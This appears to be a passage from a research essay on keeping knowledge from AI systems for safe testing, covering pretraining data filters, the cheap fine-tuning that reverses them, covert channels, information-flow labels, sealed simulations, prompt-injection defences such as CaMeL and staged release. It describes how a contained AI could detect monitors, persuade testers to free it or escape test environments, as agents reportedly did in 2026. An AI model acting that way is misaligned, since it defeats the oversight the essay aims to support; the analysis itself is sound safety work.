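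$$\text{wrongly discarded} = 100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.995 \times 0.02 = 1{,}990{,}000.$$

The filter discards nearly 2.5 million documents, and about four in five of them are harmless, because only one document in 200 was restricted to begin with. In the text that remains, about one document in 19,500 is restricted.

The effect of the 5,000 missed documents depends on which ones they are. If the filter misses documents at random, the model trains on a small sample of the whole subject. But a real filter may miss them in clusters, such as all those in a language the blocklist doesn't cover, and the model could then learn one part of the subject rather well.

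The experiments on noisy labels tested only random errors. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their own labels on 11% of tokens. They made it worse by flipping a growing share of its decisions at random. The first few extra errors weakened the filter most, and the slowdown then levelled off. Lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it removed more of both the restricted and the permitted text, compensated for the errors. Given enough training, large models still learned the permitted subjects from what was left, although heavier filtering made every model somewhat worse at everything. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training.

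They are cautious about applying their results to much larger models, which might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples that a filter misses. A filter that catches 99% of the targeted material could be adequate for one generation of models but not for the next.

The 1.99 million harmless documents also have some value. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that select for quality, not safety, and found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that such filters would reject. A developer with more computing power than text should therefore expect a broad safety filter to make its model somewhat worse. O'Brien and colleagues removed over 8% of their documents without visible harm, but they warn that standard tests might not show every effect of losing so much text.

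### The cost of regaining what a filter removed

Work on protein models gives the clearest measure of how much effort it takes to undo a filter. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The models learn by predicting hidden amino acids. The researchers prepared several versions of the training data. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of all sequences. The broadest removed every viral protein and any other protein that closely resembled one, 4.8% of sequences.

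Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The loss on viral proteins was greater in larger models. One test compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071 when the filter had removed all viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

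The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. In the most expensive case, recovering the lost performance took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost less than 80 dollars. The cost rose with model size and could become a real obstacle for much larger models. However, the researchers trained each model only once, so the differences between sizes are less certain than the overall result. The cost also excludes finding the sequences, which is a small expense for proteins because most protein sequences are public.

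Maiwald and colleagues made the same estimate for the language models of O'Brien and colleagues. They put one full run of the fine-tuning attack at about 50 dollars of computing, and reversing the filter at under 100 dollars, for someone who already has suitable documents and knows how to fine-tune a model. The two groups therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both cases the computing is cheap, and the model's protection comes from the difficulty of collecting the withheld text. A filter helps most when the text is scattered or takes an expert to recognise, and very little when anyone can download it in one file.

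Developers could try to make filtered knowledge harder to recover by also training the model on false information about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with documents that a language model had rewritten to contain false biology. It worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the restricted questions. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

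Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a blunter method. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranking ones, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step in reverse on the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting them. They did this for models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and measured how many tokens of medical research text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

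At the largest size, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one with suppression as well needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At the smallest size, the ratio was only about three. Suppression had side effects on biology, the nearest subject that the models were supposed to keep. At the largest size, the loss on biology test questions rose by 0.59 with both methods, compared with 0.44 with filtering alone. The side effects on general subjects were much smaller.

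Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text used to pretrain the largest model, since Glarou and Jaggi gave each model roughly 20 tokens per parameter. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood far more, 305 million tokens. Part of the explanation is probably that the two studies define recovery differently. A model can quickly get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues tested for specific facts. The number of tokens needed for relearning therefore means little unless the researchers also say what the model had to relearn.

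### Who drew the boundary

In all these studies, someone had already decided what belonged to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer would have to define the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour carefully, and that attempts to do so usually leave grey areas that attackers can exploit. "We do not confront this challenge here," they write, and they take the existing benchmark as their target. The other groups also relied on existing categories or tests.

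| Study | What the researchers removed | Where the boundary came from |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents on dual-use biology | The documents that accompany WMDP-Bio, and experts' labels |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical tokens or medical documents | Mostly the topics of the examinations that served as tests, with a written list of inclusions and exclusions |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins, in nested sets | A public classification of organisms, a database of viruses and their hosts, and government control lists |
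| Glarou and Jaggi | The most medical documents, up to 20% of tokens | A classifier's ranking, with a cut-off that the researchers chose |

In the studies by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford, the definition of the subject and the test come from the same source. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from WMDP-Bio documents and then tested the models on WMDP-Bio. Rathi and Radford defined medicine mostly by what appears in the exams they later gave the models. Good results on such tests are strong evidence that a filter can remove a subject once someone has defined it. They can't show that the definition includes everything an attacker would want, because neither the filter nor the test covers anything outside it.

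In Rathi and Radford's written list, medicine included virology, neurology, human physiology and the pharmaceutical industry, but not psychiatry, epidemiology, public health, cosmetic surgery or childcare. These choices are reasonable for a study of method. A team with a real danger in mind would have to defend each of them, and might want to include epidemiology.

Maiwald and colleagues had the most clearly defined topic, because biologists have given viruses official names and governments already list the ones whose export or handling they control. The researchers still had to match nine entries on the government lists by hand and delete one false match. Their filter for viruses that infect humans would also have missed three that cause disease in people, because the database listed no human host for them, so the researchers added those three.

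They also tested broader filters. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. Since the extra removals did almost no harm elsewhere, a developer of such a model who is unsure where to draw the line can filter broadly. Developers have less freedom to do this with ordinary-language text about dual-use biology, because a broad filter would also remove text that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

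This partly answers Bishop, who asked how anyone could identify the knowledge to withhold before the test. For some subjects, other people have already largely identified it, for instance by writing examinations or export controls. Those sources are much less help in identifying what might help an AI system get round its testers. Nobody sets examinations in that subject, and Babcock and colleagues' examples of useful reading ranged from hardware manuals to novels. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to material on AI evaluation, but they have not tested this.

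Better tools for defining a topic can also help people who want to restrict other topics. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment techniques, notes that keyword rules can easily remove particular facts or historical events, while classifiers can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. Someone who filters public data this way can also influence models that other developers unknowingly train on it. Both methods work on subjects other than biology, so outsiders can judge a filter only if they know who chose the subject and what the filter removed.

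### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against propensities such as toxicity than against facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two groups, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who removed toxic and other harmful material from their models' training data. Both found that, after further safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

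Those groups concluded that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies only to tendencies, not to precise facts. Their hypothesis fits the results so far, but no experiment has yet filtered both facts and tendencies from the same training text and compared the effects.

Rathi and Radford's account of refusal training also supports the case that a topic can be defined well enough to filter out. A model trained without medical tokens can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words. Removing toxic documents doesn't give a model the same clue, because the remaining documents contain nearly all the words that appear in toxic ones.

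Image generators show a similar pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes training them on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, including one with a nominal 0%. The paper notes that this 0% holds only according to the labeller that sorted the pictures, so the researchers rebuilt the collection under stricter and different definitions of "safe" and trained new models from scratch. These models still produced some unsafe images. When the researchers used real pictures instead of synthetic ones, the rate rose to 23.1%. Later fine-tuning on only safe pictures raised it further, whatever the model had been trained on before. A model that can draw people and skin may not need examples of unsafe pictures to produce them, much as CommonCanvas did not need licensed pictures of Mickey Mouse to draw him.

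Much of what designers would like to keep from a contained system resembles toxicity more than virology. The ability to manipulate people, for example, depends partly on facts but also on a general understanding of how people react, which a model can learn from almost any conversation. The successes in filtering out biology and medicine give little reason to expect that a filter could remove this ability.

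### Marking hazardous text instead of deleting it

In a dual-use field, the dangerous material and the useful material around it share most of their vocabulary, and often their concepts and chains of cause and effect. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, conclude that developers should leave the dangerous material in and teach the model when to use it. They continue training an existing model on biology text, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it on two versions of hazardous questions, so that it learns to give the hazardous answer when the marker comes before the answer and to refuse when there is no marker. In public use, the company running the model never supplies the marker, so the model refuses.

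In a 14-billion-parameter model, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because the model declined to answer most of the questions. Its average score on general knowledge and ordinary biology fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the same model only to refuse lowered its WMDP-Bio score to 1.9%, but its average on the other tests fell to 47.9% because it refused many harmless questions too.

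The overlap remained, however. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers, the marked model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions but also 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. With plain refusal training, the rates were 94.7% and 48.2%. They also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Models that had learned more of the hazardous material tended to be better at refusing only what they should, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. If this holds more widely, deleting a subject makes a model worse at distinguishing it from related subjects. But in Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment, token-filtered models separated medical questions from ordinary ones very well, which suggests that this does not apply to subjects that differ more in vocabulary.

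Lee and colleagues compare their method with unlearning and refusal training, but not with a model pretrained on filtered text, so their results don't show whether marking or filtering works better. Marking requires a company to keep the weights and control everything that reaches the model. Filtering is meant for models whose weights can be downloaded, since anyone who downloaded a marked model would get the hazardous knowledge too. Marking also doesn't help when the system itself should not know something, such as the position of a tripwire.

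Marking also requires a boundary. Lee and colleagues scored each sentence by how much closer its meaning was to a set of "manipulation" keywords than to a set of "clinical" ones, then picked a threshold for marking. A threshold set too low marks harmless sentences, so the refusals spread to them, and one set too high leaves hazardous sentences unmarked. Their threshold marked 40.5% of the text in the WMDP-Bio document collection. They therefore treated most of the collection's text as ordinary biology, although O'Brien and colleagues had used the same collection as their model of what to remove.

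Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use subjects, where developers care more about what users can get out of a model than about what it contains. They still consider it the safer choice while safeguards added after pretraining remain weak. For models with private weights, they suggest a filtered version for the public and a complete one for trusted users. Instead of training the complete version from scratch, the developer could teach the dual-use material back to the filtered one. This would be reasonably cheap for the developer, though they think it would still be quite expensive for an attacker.

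### What developers disclose

Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was or how they checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, is a little more specific. It lists duplicate text, unnecessary or undesirable personal data, and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" content among the material that automated filters removed or redacted. Its account of the filtering gives no quantities or error rates and does not mention biology, chemistry or computer security. The developer promises future detection tailored to individual harms.

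Developers of biological models have been clearer about what they exclude, perhaps because the boundaries are easier to state. Besides the genome model Evo 2, Maiwald and colleagues mention ESM3-open, a protein model. Its developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data and showed that this made the model's predictions of viral mutations substantially worse.

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details, because anyone with the documents a filter removed could use them to undo the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but not the removed documents, and Maiwald and colleagues released neither their models nor the withheld sequences. This reason hardly applies to the share of text removed or the filter's measured error rates. A developer could publish those figures, and say who defined the subject, without releasing any of the removed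 documents.

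## The case for limiting channels instead of topics

A topic filter needs a definition of its topic, and nobody has defined the knowledge that might help an AI system get round its testers. An information-flow limit avoids this problem because it restricts where information may come from, who may receive it and how much may pass, regardless of its topic.

Computer scientists developed the theory of limiting channels in the 1970s and early 1980s, mostly to stop secrets from leaking out of shared computers. Containment designers can use the same theory to limit what information reaches an AI, by treating information about the outside world as secret and the AI as a user without clearance.

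### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, for example to calculate taxes. The program could do the job badly or pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can see wrong results, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

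Some leaks are easy to foresee, such as the program writing the data to a file that its owner can open or sending the owner a message. Others use something that nobody thinks of as a message. For example, the owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount charged. A strict format for bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes/no question), but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

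A program that can only open and close files can leak data too. If the computer refuses to let one program read a file while another is writing to it, the confined program can hold a file open to signal 1 and close it to signal 0, and an accomplice can read the signal by trying to open the file. With two more files to keep time, they can exchange a steady stream of bits. The confined program could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, while the accomplice watches the machine speed up and slow down. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for passing information. Noise doesn't close such a channel, because a suitable code will get the message through however slight the effect on the machine, although perhaps very slowly.

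The simplest defence is total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between uses and never calls any other program. Lampson judged this impractical, because almost any useful program needs the operating system to read files and share out the processor. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs that were also confined or that the customer trusted. The customer has to trust the operating system, which must then block every path by which data could escape.

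Designers who restrict channels instead of topics still have to draw up a list in advance. Lampson wrote that they must enumerate every channel and block each one, but he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated his own examples as a complete list only for the sake of argument. A list of channels should still be shorter than a list of restricted topics, since a computer has a limited number of parts that two programs can both affect, whereas almost any fact might be useful to somebody.

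Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into the channels on the list. The customer could calculate the bill from published prices, as companies do with purchase orders. The operating system could slow the program down or add pointless disk activity until its visible behaviour matched what the customer had specified. This is often very inefficient, in which case the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the computer scientist Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. One idea was to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but the people using the programs can still judge time without the computer.

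### Denning's lattice of labels

Lampson asked which paths exist. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, asked which flows along them to permit. In her model, every file, variable and user has a label called a security class. A relation, written →, states which classes may pass information to which others. An operator, written ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several sources. If a program calculates a value from objects *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>n</sub>* and stores it in *b*, the step is secure only if

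$$\underline{a_1} \oplus \underline{a_2} \oplus \cdots \oplus \underline{a_n} \rightarrow \underline{b},$$

where underlining an object's name gives its class.

One of Denning's examples is a computer that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories, and information may flow only to an object whose label includes every category in the source's label. The operator ⊕ merges the sets, so a report that draws on medical and financial records gets the label {medical, financial}, and someone cleared only for medical records may not see it.

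If information may flow from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, the rules must also allow it to flow from *A* to *C*. Otherwise, a program could get around a ban on sending information from *A* to *C* by sending it through *B*. A combined label must be at least as restrictive as each of its parts, and no more restrictive than that requires. Denning showed that requirements like these, together with a finite number of classes and a lowest class whose contents may go anywhere, give the labels a mathematical structure called a lattice.

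The labels also have to account for information that is revealed without being copied. Suppose *b* starts at 1 and a program contains the instruction "if *a* = 0, set *b* to 0". When *a* is not 0, the computer skips the second half of the instruction and copies nothing. But anyone who then finds *b* still at 1 knows that *a* is not 0. Denning called this an implicit flow. People produce implicit flows too, as when a tester who has promised to object to every wrong answer confirms a right one by keeping quiet.

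Security logs can leak information in a similar way. Denning described a program that knows a secret number *x* and deliberately attempts *x* forbidden operations. The computer blocks every one, but if it also logs them, the program's owner can learn *x* by counting the log entries.

The main advantage of labels for containing an AI system is that they stay attached to information when it is reworded. Suppose the system may receive material labelled {physics} but not {staff}. Somebody writes a summary that draws on physics notes and personnel files but leaves out all the names. A topic filter might not flag it. Under Denning's rule, the summary carries the labels of both sources, {physics, staff}, so the system can't receive it, and nobody has to judge whether it is dangerous.

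The same rule also blocks harmless material. A count of the pages in the personnel files would carry the {staff} label too, even though it reveals almost nothing. Some of the systems that Denning reviewed never lowered a label, so more and more material becomes restricted as people combine sources, and somebody will eventually want exceptions. Denning's scheme for checking programs before they run also requires the programmer to declare a class for every object, and her model leaves out covert channels.

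### Non-interference

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer proposed a definition that doesn't require designers to trace each flow. It depends on whether one group's actions have any effect on what another group sees. SRI, the research institute where they worked, counts the resulting theory among the most influential in computer security.

They modelled the computer as a machine that starts in a fixed state and changes state with every command. Let *w* be a sequence of commands from various users, and let see<sub>*u*</sub>(*w*) be what user *u* sees at the end of it. Write *w* ∖ *G* for the same sequence after deleting every command that came from group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *G*′ if

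$$\mathrm{see}_u(w) = \mathrm{see}_u(w \setminus G) \quad \text{for every sequence } w \text{ and every } u \in G'.$$

A group of users *G* does not interfere with another group *G*′ if the users in *G*′ would see exactly the same thing had the users in *G* never touched the machine. A group is isolated if it does not interfere with anyone else and nobody else interferes with it. Goguen and Meseguer also used this definition to describe a permitted channel. If two groups may communicate only through certain commands, then neither may interfere with the other by using any other command.

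To turn this into an inward limit, let *G* be everyone outside the box and *G*′ the AI system. Full non-interference would mean that nothing anyone outside does can change what the system observes, so no one could ask it a question. A test therefore needs a permitted channel for the questions, and the definition then guarantees only that nothing gets in through any other channel.

The definition has two gaps that matter for containment. The first is that it compares only what happens after the machine starts and does not restrict what the machine contains beforehand. Someone could train a language model on the whole web, seal it off and still satisfy the definition. Bishop's reviewer found the same loophole in the consciousness test. To keep such a model ignorant, designers would have to treat its training text as a channel too and decide which sources to let in.

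The other gap is inference, since Goguen and Meseguer stated that their approach does not cover cases in which someone works out unauthorised information from authorised information. A permitted question can reveal far more than the person asking it intended and still be secure under their definition.

The definition can also be too strict. According to other slides from Purdue University, it may rule out some uses of encryption, because an encrypted message changes what an outsider sees even if the outsider can't read it. A looser condition, called nondeducibility, requires only that the outsider can never rule out any possible secret. But the outsider can still reason about probabilities, so a system could meet this condition and still let the outsider become 99% sure of the secret. That much confidence would be as damaging as certainty to a test that depends on an AI not knowing it is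 under observation.

### A simulated world with nothing coming in

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, applied the idea of a sealed system to machines more intelligent than people. He suggested creating them inside simulated worlds, where they could act freely but not affect ours. Researchers could watch them in many environments before deciding whether to let them out. In the ideal version, which he called the leakproof singularity, the laws of the simulated world would prevent any action inside it from having an effect outside.

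He then argued that this ideal is "impossible, or at least pointless". A system that has no effect on anyone is useless, so researchers must at least be able to observe it. Once they do, information has left the simulation and can influence them. The researchers could also release the system, and if it understood them, it could make them want to by offering to cure diseases or end poverty, or by some subtler means. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on confined systems that only answer questions, likewise describes them as safer than unrestricted ones but warns that they could still manipulate people.

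Chalmers argued that designers can't contain an AI system unless they also limit the information it receives. A system far more intelligent than people could learn a great deal about human psychology from human texts, and then behave in whatever way would persuade its observers to let it out, even without talking to them. He concluded that designers must not communicate with the system or give it access to information about people, and one of his maxims is "Minimize input".

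Chalmers didn't think that this could be complete either, because people design the simulated world and a clever inhabitant could learn about them from the design. For example, if the simulation stored distances to only a certain number of decimal places, physicists inside it might notice that space came in discrete steps. Chalmers advised designers to remove such quirks, along with any hint that the world had a designer. He thought a superintelligent system might still find clues that the designers had missed, or plan its escape just because designers might exist.

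One efficient way to build such a world would be to run its physics and its inhabitants as separate programs. Inhabitants who searched their own bodies would then not find the processes that do their thinking, and Chalmers thought they would probably conclude that mind and matter are distinct. So a design chosen to save computing power would also give them a false theory of themselves, and researchers would have to allow for that when inferring what the system would believe in the real world.

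Chalmers thought it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence, but he still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, as almost certainly safer than building them in physical bodies. In a reply to his critics, also titled *The Singularity*, he added that simulations nobody observes while they run may pose little danger, because the greatest danger of leakage comes from observing them. Superintelligent beings might leave millions of these simulations running and collect statistics only at the end.

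Yampolskiy restated Chalmers's problem in Lampson's terms. His AI confinement problem is to keep an AI system in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a "confinement authority" has approved the exchange. This definition covers information going in as well as out, whereas Lampson had worried only about information getting out. It also replaces a complete seal with one that allows approved exceptions, so designers can meet the requirement and still learn something from the system. But the authority must still decide which exchanges are safe. Yampolskiy expected his proposed protocol to delay harm but not to rule it out.

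### Counting bits in both directions

An authority that can't judge what a message means can still limit its size. Suppose testers allow a system only yes/no answers, as in the heaviest form of containment, and ask twenty questions. The number of different sets of answers is

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

The system can therefore send any one of about a million messages. That would be enough to identify one person in a city of a million, if the system and the recipient had the same numbered list of residents, but not enough to send the design of a machine.

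If the tester chooses between two follow-up questions after each of 20 answers, the choices also form one of 1,048,576 possible sequences. The system sees this sequence and so receives up to 20 bits. The testers unintentionally reveal information about themselves, because their choices depend on what they find surprising or worrying.

The true figure will usually be lower, because a predictable choice tells the system less. If the tester picks the first option with probability *p*, each choice carries on average

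$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For an even choice this is 1 bit. If the tester picks the same kind of follow-up nine times in ten, it is about 0.47, and twenty such choices carry about 9.4 bits. On the other hand, the tester may open channels that nobody counted. If the system can tell four lengths of pause apart, the pauses before twenty questions could carry another 40 bits.

Testers can close this return channel by fixing all twenty questions beforehand and asking them at fixed times regardless of the answers, but then they can't follow up on anything interesting. Even a fixed list of questions shows what its writers care about.

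Wiping the system's memory after each session also helps, and Lampson likewise required a confined program to forget everything between uses. But wiping memory doesn't help if the testers use the results to decide which system to keep. Choosing one version out of 1,024 by its behaviour puts up to 10 bits of information about the testers' preferences into the chosen version, even if no version ever receives a message. Ordinary training similarly opens an inward channel when developers reward outputs they like, as does any other change people make to a system after observing it.

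A limit on the number of bits in a message holds whatever the message is about. Twenty bits, for example, can't convey a psychology textbook. But the limit doesn't show how much harm a message can do, because one bit is enough to tell a system whether its testers have switched off a monitor. The value of a bit also depends on what the system already knows. A system can act on that answer immediately if it has read about AI evaluation, but not if it has never heard of monitors. A strict limit on message size is therefore most useful for a system that starts with little knowledge of the world, unlike present-day language models.

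### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

The designers of a closed world list what the system may have instead of what it may not have. Computer security involves a similar choice between running only approved programs and blocking known bad ones. If designers forget to forbid a dangerous document, it can reach the system and may go unnoticed for years. Leaving something off a permitted list usually prevents the system from doing part of its job, and somebody will probably notice and complain.

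A permitted list also suits designers who don't yet know what their system will be able to do. They don't have to imagine every use the system might find for a novel or a hardware manual, because neither is on the list. Sutskever's imagined teachers and Wu and Xiao's two agents both started with what to include.

The difficulty is to show that the permitted material contains no clues to the rest. Let *A* be the permitted material, *R* the restricted set, and Cn(*A*) everything that the system could work out from *A*. Leaving *R* out of *A* is easy, but the designers need the stronger condition

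$$\mathrm{Cn}(A) \cap R = \varnothing,$$

which means that nothing restricted follows from what they permitted. Cn grows with the system's ability, so a permitted list, like a forbidden one, may need rewriting for each new model. The condition also mentions *R*, so designers who want to check it have to say what they are afraid of after all, if only roughly.

Even a system allowed to know only chess could pick up clues about its makers. If the designers use the ordinary English names of the pieces, it learns that its makers have words for kings, queens, knights and bishops, which suggests monarchy, warfare and a church. If they replace the names with numbers, the rules still describe two evenly matched sides that take turns, so the system might suspect that its makers come in groups and compete. It might also notice that the rules are too neat to have arisen by accident. None of this would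 help it much, but the designers would have to argue that for each clue, which becomes much harder when the system is allowed to know enough to be useful.

Lists of permitted knowledge therefore work best for narrow jobs. The designers of a system that plays games or schedules trains can describe everything it needs to know. A general assistant needs to know something about almost everything, including people, so a list that covered its needs would restrict little.

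### Labelling by source in language-model agents

Denning's labels have recently been used in agents, language models that can act through tools such as email and web browsers. An agent has to read text written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it. A web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's private files, for example. This attack is called prompt injection. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, but the training sometimes fails. Labelling text by its source offers a defence that doesn't depend on recognising malicious instructions.

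*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that divides work between two models. One model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, such as emails or web pages, and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but has no access to tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

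Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice. The first model plans the payment without having read the invoice. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the user's tax records as well, that instruction can't add a step to the plan, because the only model that reads it can't issue commands. A false account number could still enter the plan as a value. The software would record that the number came from the invoice, and a suitable policy would stop the payment until the user confirmed it.

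If the software works as specified, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the planned sequence of actions or send data where the policy forbids. It does not guarantee that the text is true or that a summary of it is accurate. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in settings such as office work, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

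CaMeL also inherits the older problems. A stricter mode deals with the implicit flows Denning described by extending CaMeL's records to values that affect which branch of a program runs. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that side channels, a problem Lampson identified, remain.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with a system called Fides, which labels each piece of data with how confidential it is and how far to trust it. Software then applies the policy the same way every time, without relying on a language model's judgment. Fides can also hide selected information from the model that does the planning.

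These systems mainly limit what untrusted text can make an agent do, rather than what information the agent has. But CaMeL's planning model is a working example of restricting information by its source. The model never receives the contents of the user's inbox, so nobody has to list which emails are dangerous. This restriction applies only to the task at hand, since the same model may have been pretrained on much of the web.

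People still have to set the labels. In CaMeL, whoever deploys the agent writes the policies, and the user may have to approve actions that a policy would otherwise block. A user who gets too many approval requests may start approving them without reading them. The policies also depend on judgments about particular sources. For example, a company might trust its staff directory and forget that employees can write whatever they like in their profiles.

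### What designers still have to decide in advance

Every version of the view requires someone to make decisions before the system runs. Lampson needed a list of channels, Denning needed a class for every object, and Yampolskiy needed an authority to approve exceptions. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged this when they described four stages, in which designers find out what security a community needs, express it formally, model the system and verify that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical. A proof can't show that the requirement is the right one or that the model matches the machine.

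In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had reached real organisations from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. The developers had chosen to restrict channels, but their descriptions of the environments were wrong.

People are the hardest channel to describe. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) lists persuading developers and operators as one way an advanced system might interfere with its own testing. Engineers can measure how many bits per second a cable carries, but nobody has a comparable figure for what a tester reveals by hesitating or asking the same question twice. Any verification also has theoretical limits, which *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* derives from computability theory.

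Still, these decisions differ in kind from the ones Bishop worried about. Designers who list forbidden knowledge have to predict what an unfamiliar system could do with each fact, whereas listing channels requires them to know their own equipment and procedures, which they can inspect before the system exists. They can make mistakes in that list, but they can also hire someone to look for them.

How much limiting channels helps depends on where the restricted knowledge is. The positions of tripwires and the personal details of researchers may exist only in a few files that the developers control. They can keep those files away from the system without defining "information useful for evading a test", which no topic filter can do reliably. Dangerous virology, however, is scattered across journals, textbooks and web pages, most of which also contain harmless material that developers want their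 models to learn. Excluding every source that contains some virology would also exclude much of biology.

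## The case for setting restrictions in stages

Topic filters and information-flow limits both depend on decisions that designers make before the system exists. Staged evaluation lets designers correct those decisions later. Testers start with a system that knows little or can do little, study it, and let it learn more only when the results justify it. Their first list of restricted knowledge can therefore be wrong, as long as it restricts too much rather than too little. Bishop's objection, by contrast, assumes that testers decide only once what to withhold.

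### One round of the procedure

A team first withholds everything it suspects is dangerous and divides this material into blocks. It then trains pairs of models that have the same design and amount of training and differ only in whether their training text included a particular block. If one model can do something dangerous that the other can't, and the difference is too large to be chance, the block is responsible. The team adds the harmless blocks to the permitted text, keeps the dangerous ones out or divides them more finely, and repeats the comparison with the enlarged text.

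In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald and colleagues tested how withholding some viral families from the training data affected models' predictions for the others, although they were not deciding what to release. At 650 million parameters, it had little effect. This suggests that a developer could restore one family without restoring much ability with the rest.

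The team also needs a rule for release, and it should write the rule before seeing any results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is building a model for veterinary researchers and has withheld two blocks, one on animal viruses and one on laboratory methods. It tests each model on *n* = 400 tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and on a separate set of useful tasks. If a model completes a share *p̂* of the hazardous tasks, the company will accept its training text only if

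$$\hat{p} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} < 0.10.$$

The left-hand side is a cautious upper estimate of the model's true success rate. A model whose true rate is exactly 10% would pass by luck about once in 20 tests. The company also requires each addition to raise the share of useful tasks completed by at least two percentage points.

| Training text | Hazardous tasks completed | Upper estimate | Useful tasks completed |
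|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 3% | 4.4% | 60% |
| Starting set and animal viruses | 5% | 6.8% | 68% |
| Starting set and laboratory methods | 4% | 5.6% | 65% |
| Starting set and both blocks | 8% | 10.2% | 73% |

One block raises the hazard score by two points and the other by one, so either passes alone, but together they raise it by five and fail. The company therefore adds the block on animal viruses, which helps its users more, and continues to withhold the laboratory methods. It could then split the methods block and test the parts. It could also test the combined model on 1,600 tasks, where a score of 8% would give an upper estimate of 9.1% and pass.

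The rule is much weaker, however, if the company keeps rearranging the blocks until something passes. If the true rate is 10%, ten independent attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one lucky pass. A careful company would count its attempts and use fresh tasks for the final decision.

The company still has to decide in advance which dangers to guard against, because it must choose the 400 tasks and the 10% limit. But writing tasks that represent a danger is easier than listing every text that might contribute to it. This is the main advantage of staging over a fixed list, and it disappears when nobody knows how to write the tasks.

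### Why the starting point should be strict

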